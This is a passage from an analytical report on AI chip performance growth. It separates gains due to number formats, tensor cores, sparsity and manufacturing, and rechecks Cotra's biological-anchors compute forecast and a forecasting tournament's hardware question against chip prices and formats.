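4. To get yearly growth, divide a logarithm by the number of years and convert back with the exponential function.

| Cause | Factor | Natural log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
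| Faster BF16 arithmetic | 1.6 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Extra speed in NVFP4 | 2.19 | 0.78 | 85% |
| Sparse counting | 0.71 | −0.34 | −37% |
| Total | 2.5 | 0.92 | 100% |

Sparse counting has a negative share because it inflates Rubin's headline speed less than Blackwell's.

### Three kinds of cause

A forecaster also needs to know which causes will keep working. They fall into three groups:

- A counting convention changes the rated number, but every job takes as long as before. The H100's sparse speed is an example, since hardly anyone uses its kind of sparsity.
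- A one-time gain makes real jobs faster, but engineers can't repeat it. The arrival of tensor cores is an example.
- A repeatable gain is one that engineers can expect to make again, such as smaller transistors.

Only part of the rated speedup from narrower numbers is a gain in useful computation. NVIDIA rates Blackwell four times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. A training run that does 85% of its arithmetic in NVFP4 and the rest in BF16, as Nemotron 3 Ultra's roughly did, is 1 / (0.15 + 0.85 / 4) = 2.8 times as fast at peak speeds. On average, each operation in that run did only about 0.75 times as much useful work as a BF16 operation, so useful computation rose by a factor of 2.8 × 0.75, or about 2.1. The rated factor of 4 is therefore a real gain of 2.1 multiplied by a factor of 1.9 that exists only in the rating. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the rated gain is real.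 The real part is probably larger for a company that serves finished models in NVFP4, because the models lose little accuracy.

Price can rise or fall. A fall is repeatable if manufacturing got cheaper, but a seller can't keep cutting its profit margin indefinitely.

### Huang's law

*IEEE Spectrum* magazine coined the name "Huang's law" and a *Wall Street Journal* column popularised it, according to *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on NVIDIA's blog. The column defined the law as performance more than doubling every two years (quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*). NVIDIA defines it as a doubling every year (Merritt, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*). Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain, and doubling every year a 1,024-fold gain.

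Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, supported the faster version in his conference slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), which show single-chip speed for running AI models rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. Dally labelled the axis as 8-bit integer operations, but that label is accurate for only some of the chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | What the figure counts | Gain over the previous chip |
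|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | FP32, general cores | – |
| M40 | 6.84 | FP32, general cores | 1.7 |
| P100 | 21.2 | FP16, general cores | 3.1 |
| V100 | 125 | FP16, tensor cores | 5.9 |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | INT8, tensor cores | 2.1 |
| A100 | 1,248 | INT8, tensor cores, sparse | 4.8 |
| H100 | 4,000 | FP8 or INT8, tensor cores, sparse | 3.2 |

Every step after the M40 except the last changes the number format, the type of core or the treatment of zeros. Dally divided the whole gain among four causes. This report adds the shares and the last column to his figures.

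| Cause | Factor | Natural log | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 2.77 | 40% | Part counting, part one-time |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 2.53 | 37% | One-time |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 0.92 | 13% | Repeatable |
| Sparsity | 2 | 0.69 | 10% | Counting |
| Total | 1,000 | 6.91 | 100% | |

The total gain of roughly 1,000-fold over ten years is a doubling every year. Without the gain from number formats, the remaining 62.5-fold improvement is 1.5-fold a year. Removing sparsity as well leaves 1.4-fold a year. The manufacturing process, which went from 28 to 5 nanometres in that decade, contributed about 10% a year.

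"Complex instructions" is Dally's term for what tensor cores do. Before each calculation, a GPU has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the inputs, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Dally's figures. A 16-bit multiply-add (two FLOP) takes only 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that issues one instruction for each multiply-add uses 15.8 picojoules per FLOP, nearly all of it on overhead. The matrix instruction that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 uses 110 picojoules to do 128 FLOP, plus the same 30 of overhead, or 1.1 picojoules per FLOP. This cuts energy per FLOP 14-fold at the same precision, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

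This gain has nearly run out. In a 2026 lecture, Dally put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would make the chips only about 12% more efficient.

### How much credit belongs to the number format

Dally's factor of 16 for number formats is larger than the speedup a specification sheet would show. On the H100, FP8 is only four times as fast as FP32 on the same type of core. Dally bases his factor on energy savings, and the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. His slides list 4.6 picojoules for an FP32 multiplication and addition. An 8-bit integer multiplication with a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.3 picojoules, about a fifteenth as much.

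Rated speeds give another way to split the same 1,000-fold gain. The H100's general cores are 17 times as fast as the K20X's in FP32 (67 / 3.94). Its tensor cores are 7.4 times as fast as its general cores, and halving the bit width twice gives another factor of 4.

| Cause | Dally's split | Split by rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower numbers | 16 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Complex instructions or tensor cores | 12.5 (37%) | 7.4 (29%) |
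| Sparsity | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 (13%) | – |
| Faster general cores | – | 17 (41%) |

The factor of 17 includes better manufacturing, but also bigger chips that draw more power. Dally's list has no separate factor for power, although Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power rating of each year's fastest GPU rose 8.6% a year, or about 2.3-fold in a decade. Dally's four factors must therefore already include the effect of that increase.

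The better split depends on its purpose. A chip designer with a fixed power budget has good reason to use Dally's, because narrower numbers free up power for additional circuits. A forecaster works with published speeds, which usually double when the number of bits is halved, and so would divide by 4 instead of 16 to remove the effect of the format change. That leaves 250-fold growth over the decade, or 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold.

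Epoch AI concluded that tensor cores and narrower formats account for about half of the improvement in AI chips since their introduction. This is close to the split by rated speed, in which the two add up to 49%.

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to each format across chips from many makers, then measured each line's average gap from the FP32 line on general cores. The gap was about 6-fold for TF32, 11-fold for 16-bit formats and 13-fold for INT8. A rough calculation from these gaps gives the "about half" figure. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years in Epoch AI's 2023 analysis, which gives a 15-fold gain from 2016 to 2025. If formats and tensor cores add another 12-fold, their share of the total gain on a log scale is ln 12 / (ln 12 + ln 15) = 48%.

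The method assumes that the trend lines for different number formats are nearly parallel, and Epoch AI states that they have been so far. NVIDIA's recent chips fit that assumption poorly. The H100 is 15 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in FP32 on its general cores, and for Blackwell Ultra the ratio is 31. If other makers' chips follow the same pattern, the share of recent gains that comes from tensor cores and number formats will be well above half.

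### The MIT objection

The 2024 version of Huang's law, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, implies growth of 138% a year. The fastest rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT find is 73%, for FP16 with sparsity. They attribute the gap to the mixing of number formats and to the small sample of only five GPUs or chip generations.

The number format explains a little more than half of the gap between the 138% annual growth in NVIDIA's series and the 73% in the MIT trend. Blackwell does 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4 and 5,000 in sparse FP16. The sparse FP16 figure is 263 times the 2016 chip's 19 TFLOP/s, which works out to growth of 101% a year. The other 28 percentage points come from the choice of chips and dates. NVIDIA's series follows flagship chips and starts in 2016, just before tensor cores, while the MIT trend covers 102 GPUs over 18 years.

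The objection is right about the format, but correcting for it doesn't eliminate the difference between the two rates. With only the format change removed, the growth rate still includes the one-time gain from introducing tensor cores.

### Dally's 2026 update

Dally extended his split to Blackwell in a lecture at the National University of Singapore on 20 May 2026 (NUS, *The engine behind the AI revolution*, 2026). According to the transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), the gain had reached 5,000-fold in 12 years. He attributed a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and 2 to putting two dies in one package, which leaves about 13 for complex instructions.

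The factor of 32 doesn't quite match his explanation. He described three halvings of the bit width, from 32 bits to 4, each increasing speed by a factor of four or nearly four, which would multiply to almost 64. The total would be 32 if the last halving, from FP8 to FP4, only doubled the speed, as it did on Blackwell's specification sheet.

Comparing his two splits isolates the step from the H100 to Blackwell.

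| Cause | 2023 split | 2026 split | Change | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 32 | 2.0 | 43% |
| Dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 43% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 13 | 1.04 | 3% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 100% |

FP4 and the second die account for 86% of the latest fivefold gain. Dally joked that NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling two dies one GPU. A second die makes real jobs faster, and NVIDIA could add more dies in future. But each extra die uses more silicon and power, so much of the gain disappears in a series of speed per dollar.

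### Epoch AI's price-performance series

Epoch AI's 2026 series measures total processing performance (TPP) per dollar, so it weights operations by bit width and leaves out sparsity. A change in number format should therefore distort the series much less than it distorts Huang's law, but the GB300 is an exception.

The series covers 24 kinds of chip. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined TPP of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. This measure grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

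In the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 scored 1.76 and the GB300 scored 2.33, where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price. Epoch AI's own hardware table gives both chips the same 16-bit speed. Three further checks show that the GB300's lead comes from 4-bit arithmetic:

- NVIDIA's comparison, which Wccftech reproduces, shows equal FP8 speeds and a 1.5-fold lead for the GB300 in dense NVFP4. The standalone versions differ by the same factor, from 9,000 to 13,500 TFLOP/s, in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.
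- Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016. The P100's 9.3 TFLOP/s in FP32 gives it a TPP of about 298. In NVFP4 the GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, which is 201 times as much. In FP8 it has 40,000, only 134 times as much.
- A 1.5-fold speed advantage and a 1.32-fold advantage per dollar imply that the GB300 costs 13% more than the GB200. If the two chips had equal credited speeds, the GB300 would have to be 24% cheaper, which is unlikely for a newer chip with more memory.

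A buyer who computes only in 8 or 16 bits would therefore get about 12% less arithmetic per dollar from the GB300 than from the GB200. Part of the higher price pays for memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

### Refitting the series

The refit below calculates the GB300's TPP from its 8-bit or 16-bit speed, which gives two-thirds of the published TPP. All other figures are as Epoch AI published them.

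1. For each quarter, multiply each chip's score by the money spent on it, add up the results and divide by total spending. In the last quarter of 2025, this gives 139.8 / 60.1 = 2.32.
2. Replace the GB300's score of 2.33 with 1.55. The GB300 took 53% of spending in that quarter, so the average falls to 114.9 / 60.1 = 1.91.
3. Number the 12 quarters t = 0 to 11 and take the natural logarithm of each average. The slope of the best-fitting line is the sum of (t − 5.5) × ln(average), divided by 143. It is 14.27 / 143 = 0.0998 per quarter for the published series and 12.11 / 143 = 0.0847 for the adjusted one.
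4. Multiply by four and convert to yearly growth. The published series gives e^0.399 = 1.49, which matches Epoch AI's 49%. The adjusted series gives e^0.339 = 1.40, or 40% a year.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025, published | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |
| 2025, GB300 at two-thirds | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

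After the adjustment, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 to 2.05 years. The adjusted series also stops rising after the third quarter of 2025. Because the GB300 arrived only in the last three quarters, a one-time change in a single chip has a large effect on a trend fitted to three years.

Valuing the GB300 at two-thirds is the strictest choice because it leaves out the additional 4-bit speed. For a run that does 85% of its arithmetic in NVFP4 and the rest in BF16, the GB300 would be about 1.24 times as fast as the GB200 at peak speeds. Using that ratio instead of 1.5 gives growth of 45% a year. A company that serves models entirely in NVFP4, and can keep the circuits busy, could reasonably use the published 49%.

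All three rates lie within Epoch AI's confidence interval, so the correction is modest compared with the statistical uncertainty. But the interval reflects the scatter of the quarterly averages around the trend line. The choice of rating for the GB300 shifts the averages themselves, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove that shift.

The prices also depend on a convention. Epoch AI values NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they mostly use the chips themselves or rent them out. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38. In the last quarter of 2025, the two chips made up 5% of spending and 11% of the performance bought. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method makes them look better than they would at the price an outside buyer would pay.

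### What raised performance per dollar

The same method can split the gain from an H100 bought in early 2023, which scored 0.80, to a GB300 bought in late 2025.

| Cause | Factor | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second die | 2.00 | 65% | Repeatable, but uses more silicon |
| Faster dies in 8 and 16 bits | 1.26 | 22% | Repeatable |
| Extra speed in NVFP4 | 1.50 | 38% | One-time |
| Higher price per GPU | 0.77 | −25% | Can go either way |
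| Total | 2.91 | 100% | |

Over those 11 quarters, performance per dollar grew 47% a year. Without the 4-bit gain, growth falls to 27%. The H100's circuits didn't change over the same period, but its score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose.

Over a longer period, the largest gain came from using tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of a P100 at its 2016 launch price, and costs about 5.5 times as much. The GB300's general cores are 8.6 times as fast, using tensor cores instead gives a further factor of 15.6, and the extra 4-bit speed gives another 1.5. Multiplying these gains and dividing by 5.5 for the price gives the 37-fold improvement, or about 49% a year over nine years. With general cores alone, performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold (8.6 / 5.5), or 5% a year.

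### Why the bits can't keep halving

The width of NVIDIA's main AI number format has halved three times since 2016, from 32 bits to 4. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, which can take only two values. Extending Dally's 16-fold format gain for another decade would require four more halvings if each one doubled the rated speed, and numbers would then be a quarter of a bit wide.

Each halving of the bit width also shrinks the data by less. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including its part of the shared scale. With the same scales, a 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5. Going from FP32 to NVFP4 cut the data per number about sevenfold, while going from NVFP4 to one bit would cut it only threefold.

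Making arithmetic more efficient also helps less once it no longer accounts for most of a chip's energy use. On a test accelerator in Dally's slides, the arithmetic circuits used 47% of the energy, and storing and moving data used the rest. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, that chip would do only 1 / 0.53 = 1.9 times as much work per joule.

In the Singapore lecture, Dally credited two rounding techniques with making 4-bit numbers practical. The first, clipping, sets the scale so that a few unusually large values get cut off and the rest keep finer steps. He estimated that it gives 4-bit numbers almost the accuracy of 6-bit ones. The second gives each group of 16 values its own scale, which he estimated adds roughly one more bit of accuracy. A 2-bit format would need further improvements of this size, since it has only four possible values.

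Dally is more optimistic. He said designers can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that NVIDIA's unreleased chips involve ideas he couldn't discuss. He also mentioned arithmetic coding, a compression method that can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. This reduces storage and data traffic, but a chip generally has to unpack the numbers before multiplying them. Dally agreed that the next step would be harder than going from FP32 to FP16, but still expected "a bunch of doublings".

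He knows NVIDIA's plans better than outside analysts do, so a usable format below 4 bits is quite possible. But Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, didn't add one. Its fastest format is still NVFP4, and NVIDIA made it faster by shifting more of the chip's capacity to narrow formats. That method has a limit too, because NVIDIA can only move so much capacity away from 16-bit arithmetic.

### Memory bandwidth

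Faster arithmetic helps only if the chip can fetch its inputs quickly enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU reads its main memory, doubled every 3.4 years and memory size every 3.3 years, while FP16 speed doubled every 1.4 years. The number of FP16 operations a GPU can do for each byte it reads therefore grew 32.5% a year, or 41% with sparse counting.

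The gap is wider per dollar. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years, while FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year. A job that spends nearly all its time reading memory therefore doesn't benefit from most of the published growth in price-performance.

Generating text for a single user is such a job. Dally explained in the Singapore lecture that the model has to read every weight to produce each token but uses each weight in only one multiplication. Suppose a model with 55 billion weights, all in NVFP4, runs on one Blackwell Ultra GPU.

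1. At 4.5 bits each, the weights take up 31 gigabytes.
2. The GPU reads 8 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, so it can go through the weights about 260 times a second. That caps its output at 260 tokens per second.
3. Each token needs about 110 billion FLOP, so the GPU does 28 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. This is 0.2% of its dense NVFP4 peak of 15 PFLOP/s.

SemiAnalysis lists the same 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the B200, the standalone Blackwell, so the Ultra's 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic wouldn't produce any more tokens here. Users served at the same time share each reading of the weights. The Ultra would need about 530 simultaneous users to reach its arithmetic peak, and the Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack about 350. Each user also adds a record of earlier tokens that the GPU must read separately, so the real limit would be lower. Faster arithmetic does help when the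 model reads a long prompt, because it processes all the tokens together.

Training is a mixture of the two. If a GPU spends 40% of a run calculating and 60% waiting for data, making the arithmetic 1.5 times as fast cuts the time to 0.6 + 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.87 of the original, a 15% speed-up. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would make the run only 1 / 0.6 = 1.7 times as fast. Narrower numbers help more than other ways of speeding up the arithmetic because they also shorten the wait for data. SemiAnalysis credits them with easing this memory limit for models with billions of weights. The extra NVFP4 circuits in Blackwell Ultra don't shorten the wait, because Blackwell already ran the same 4-bit numbers.

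The next table shows how many operations each chip can do per byte it reads from memory, using dense speeds. The H100's bandwidth comes from Dally's slides.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte in BF16 | FLOP per byte in the fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.4 TB/s | 290 | 580 (FP8) |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8 TB/s | 310 | 1,880 (NVFP4) |
| Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 210 | 1,820 (NVFP4) |

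Memory bandwidth has lately grown faster than its long-run trend. From Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, it rose 2.4-fold, slightly more than dense NVFP4 speed (2.3-fold). The MIT trend ends in 2025, so it doesn't include this jump. NVIDIA's page lists 19.2 TB/s for Rubin, while Tom's Hardware gives 22 TB/s. A job limited only by memory bandwidth would run 2.4 times as fast on Rubin as on Blackwell Ultra with NVIDIA's figure, and 2.75 times as fast with the higher one.

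## Checking a forecast's hardware input

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply the money a developer might spend by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. FLOP per dollar depends on the chip, its price, its utilisation rate and the number format, but forecasters often publish the figure without naming the format. An H100 provides 15 times as many FLOP per dollar in FP16 on its tensor cores as in FP32 on its general cores, so a reader who doesn't know the format can't check an old forecast by looking up today's figure.

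1. Work out which chip, price, utilisation and format produce the published number.
2. Calculate the outcome from a newer chip on the same basis.
3. Compare the two, and only then call the forecast a hit or a miss.

### The biological-anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the best-known compute-based forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

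She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using six comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ FLOP, starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, counts the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution.

She then projected how much computation a developer could buy. Epoch AI summarises the three trends she used:

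- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years.

Combining the two parts gave a 47% chance that the computation for TAI would be affordable before 2050, and a 78% chance before 2100. The hardware input was 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. In the forecast, the price of computation halves twice by 2025, which raises the input to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected the largest training run that year to cost $1 billion.

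Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), released with the draft, cautioned that many of these inputs weren't pinned down well. She considered the hardware prices the most likely of all her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", since she had read no industry forecasts and interviewed no hardware experts.

### Which format gives 10¹⁷

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's later explanation of the figure. She had assumed a V100 rented for about $1 an hour and running at about one-third of its rated speed. She doesn't mention a number format, but the arithmetic suggests one.

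1. An hour at one-third utilisation is worth 1,200 seconds at full speed.
2. In FP16 on the tensor cores, the V100 does 125 TFLOP/s, so a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
3. In FP32 on the general cores, it does 15.7 TFLOP/s, so a dollar buys 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The FP16 result rounds to 10¹⁷, and the FP32 result is five times too low. Two of Cotra's other remarks are also consistent with FP16. She expected AI developers to gain a factor of about 2 by switching to 8-bit arithmetic "rather than 16-bit", and she wrote that NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100. The A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores (312 against 125 TFLOP/s), but only about 1.2 times as fast in FP32 on the general cores.

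The $1 price is also a choice. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud*, a guide for researchers, lists V100s from the three big cloud companies at $0.61 to $0.93 an hour if the company can interrupt the job. Otherwise they cost about $3 an hour, and at that price the FP16 figure falls to 5 × 10¹⁶.

Utilisation matters as much as number format. Epoch AI puts it between 20% and 70% for machine-learning training, a 3.5-fold range that is wider than the gap between FP16 and FP8.

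### The precision gain inside the trend

Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years also includes an assumption about number formats. She expected a one-time gain of about 6-fold within five to ten years as designers specialised chips for deep learning. This seems to be the product of two gains she described separately, a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of about 3 from cheaper communication. She estimated that communication made up 70–80% of the cost of a GPU.

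A price that halves every 2.5 years falls 1,024-fold in 25 years. If that fall includes the whole 6-fold gain, the remaining improvement is 171-fold, or a halving time of 3.4 years. Removing only the 8-bit gain gives a halving time of 2.8 years.

In February 2022 Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that her trend was too fast. He cited a finding by the research organisation Median Group that the price of computation had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. He expected the price to halve every three to four years, or more slowly as engineers approached physical limits, and gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

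Cotra defended the 2.5 years by arguing that prices had fallen faster over a much longer period and across more than one kind of hardware. She thought the slow decade was too short to support a 50-year projection.

One reply to Barnett suggested that the relevant price is that of computation for large AI training runs, and that specialised chips, better networking and "lower-res floating point operations" would make it fall faster than the price of computation in general. The commenter expected the faster fall to last perhaps ten years. Another reply cautioned that speeds on specification sheets don't translate directly into useful training speed. For the language model GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, the developers had named the links between chips as their bottleneck.

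The published price series support both sides, depending on the format. AI Impacts' release prices imply a doubling time of 3.7 years in FP32, close to Barnett's number, and 2.3 years in FP16, close to Cotra's. More recent data support the commenter, as Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, or about every two years without Blackwell Ultra's extra 4-bit speed. Barnett's objection therefore looks wrong for the first few years of the forecast, but it could still hold for the following decades because designers can't repeat the move to narrower numbers many more times.

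A third commenter doubted long extrapolations because the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles only about every 25. If both trends continued, by around 2080 a single factory would cost more than the world produces in a year.

### The revised forecast and the outcome

In August 2022 Cotra raised her starting point and left the halving time alone. She made three corrections:

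- The A100 did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used.
- Utilisation had improved from about a third to about a half.

Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4. Her forecast for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Both figures count 16-bit operations on tensor cores.

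The two versions need to be checked against different prices, because the first is a rental price and the second is what a large buyer pays. For the first, $2.85 an hour is reasonable, because Latent Space calculated in August 2024 that the owner of a new H100 had to charge more than that for short rentals to beat the stock market. For the second, the calculation below spreads an H100's price of $30,000 over three years, or $1.14 an hour. That is 2.5 times lower than the rental price, the same discount that Cotra assumed.

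| Forecast for 2025 | Basis | Forecast FLOP per dollar | H100 outcome in FP16, tensor cores | H100 outcome in FP32, general cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 version | Rented, one-third utilisation | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2022 version | Bought, half utilisation | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Measured in Cotra's own unit, her 2020 forecast was almost exactly right for someone who rented, and her 2022 forecast was 2.4 times too high for someone who bought H100s. A Blackwell Ultra GPU at about $42,000 narrows that gap, giving 2.8 × 10¹⁸ BF16 FLOP per dollar on the same basis. These costs leave out electricity and networking, and including them would lower the FLOP per dollar somewhat. In FP32, both forecasts look far too high, one by a factor of 14 and the other by a factor of 36.

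The result for renters also depends on the year. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) reports that Google is paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, a mix of GB200s and GB300s. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price, which had risen 40% since February. At one-third utilisation, a dollar buys 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in BF16 under this contract, about a third less than it bought on a rented H100 in 2024.

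An analyst who switched from FP16 to the newer chips' NVFP4 speed would miss this price rise. Even at the GB200's slower NVFP4 rate, the contract gives 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which looks like a 2.6-fold improvement on the H100. The contract also reverses the direction of one of Cotra's corrections, because a very large customer is now paying more than the spot price instead of less.

### A tournament question without a format

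The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast long-term risks to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and 89 were experts.

Question 47 asked what the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on "a widely-used processor" would be, in 2021 dollars, at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The organisers based the price on the chip's retail price at release. The question doesn't specify a number format or whether tensor cores count.

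The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar converted the answers into Cotra's units. The median forecast for 2024 from about 30 superforecasters was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving time of 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years.

The next table compares that range with two chips that were on sale by the end of 2024. It assumes each chip runs at its rated speed for three years, because the question is about the price of speed and doesn't allow for idle time. NVIDIA launched the RTX 4090, a gaming card with an FP32 speed of 82.6 TFLOP/s, in 2022 at $1,599.

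| Chip, price and format | FLOP per dollar | Compared with the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $30,000, FP32 on general cores | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | Below it |
| H100 at $30,000, FP16 on tensor cores | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | Above it |
| H100 at $30,000, FP8 on tensor cores | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | Above it |
| RTX 4090 at $1,599, FP32 on general cores | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | Above it |

The superforecasters were too optimistic judged by the H100's FP32 speed and too pessimistic judged by its 16-bit speed. The choice of chip matters as much as the format, since the RTX 4090 gives 23 times as many FP32 operations per dollar as the H100. The placings in the last column stay the same if the chips last two or five years instead of three, but they do change with utilisation. At Cotra's original utilisation of one-third, the H100's FP16 figure drops to 1.0 × 10¹⁸, which is inside the range.

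The question's wording fits the gaming card better than the H100, because the gaming card has a retail price, is widely used and is far cheaper per GFLOPS. If that card is the right one, the median forecast was at least seven times too low, whatever format the organisers had in mind, because the card's tensor cores are even faster.

The superforecasters predicted less computation per dollar for 2024 than buyers could already get. The lowest release price in AI Impacts' data from 2017 onwards was $0.03 per GFLOPS in FP32, which over three years comes to 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, twice the top of the superforecasters' range. One team explained in its written rationale that many of its members had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article on GPU prices, and so predicted prices worse than those "already achieved".

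A gaming card suits the tournament's question but not Cotra's, because a developer can't train a leading model efficiently on gaming cards. *Report on frontier model training* (2023) estimated that NVIDIA's best gaming GPU had more processing power for machine learning than the GPU used to train GPT-4, at a tenth of the price. It attributed AI chips' higher price mainly to their memory and links to other chips, and plausibly in part to NVIDIA's near-monopoly.

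The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar compared the tournament's 7 × 10¹⁷ with Cotra's revised 3.8 × 10¹⁸ and suggested that bulk discounts explain most of the difference. A 2.5-fold discount accounts for only about half of the 5.4-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest probably comes from the outdated data and from the two numbers measuring different things.

The halving times also differ in their units. Cotra's 2.5 years includes gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar point out that the superforecasters left these gains out because they were irrelevant to the tournament's question, and attribute the long-run difference mostly to disagreement about whether new technologies, such as optical computing, will make computation much cheaper.

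Over 25 years, a halving time of 2.5 years gives a 1,024-fold gain and one of 4.1 years gives a 68-fold gain, a 15-fold difference. If Cotra's trend includes all of her 6-fold one-time gain, that gain accounts for about two-thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent disagreement about hardware may therefore come from counting different things.

### How far a wrong unit moves a date

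A compute forecast gives a date by finding when the computation a developer can afford reaches the computation required. Affordable computation grows roughly exponentially, so an error in its starting level shifts the date by

years = ln(size of the error) / ln(yearly growth)

Effective compute is the number of FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own inputs give slower growth after 2025, about 2.5-fold a year, and 1.8-fold once spending reaches its cap.

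| Yearly growth in effective compute | Shift from a 2-fold error | Shift from a 15-fold error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10.7-fold | 0.3 years | 1.1 years |

Confusing FP16 with FP8 speeds, or the H100's FP32 speed with its 16-bit tensor speed, would produce errors of these sizes. Either error matters less when the forecast's other inputs are growing quickly.

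Of her biological comparisons, Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to a neural network that needs between about 17 minutes and 12 days of experience to learn whether a change to it helped. She centred her estimate of the compute needed to train it on about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The requirement is 75 million times larger, which is 26.2 doublings.
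3. Cheaper chips add 0.4 doublings a year, higher spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.4 (taking a halving time of 2.5 years), or 1.3 in total.
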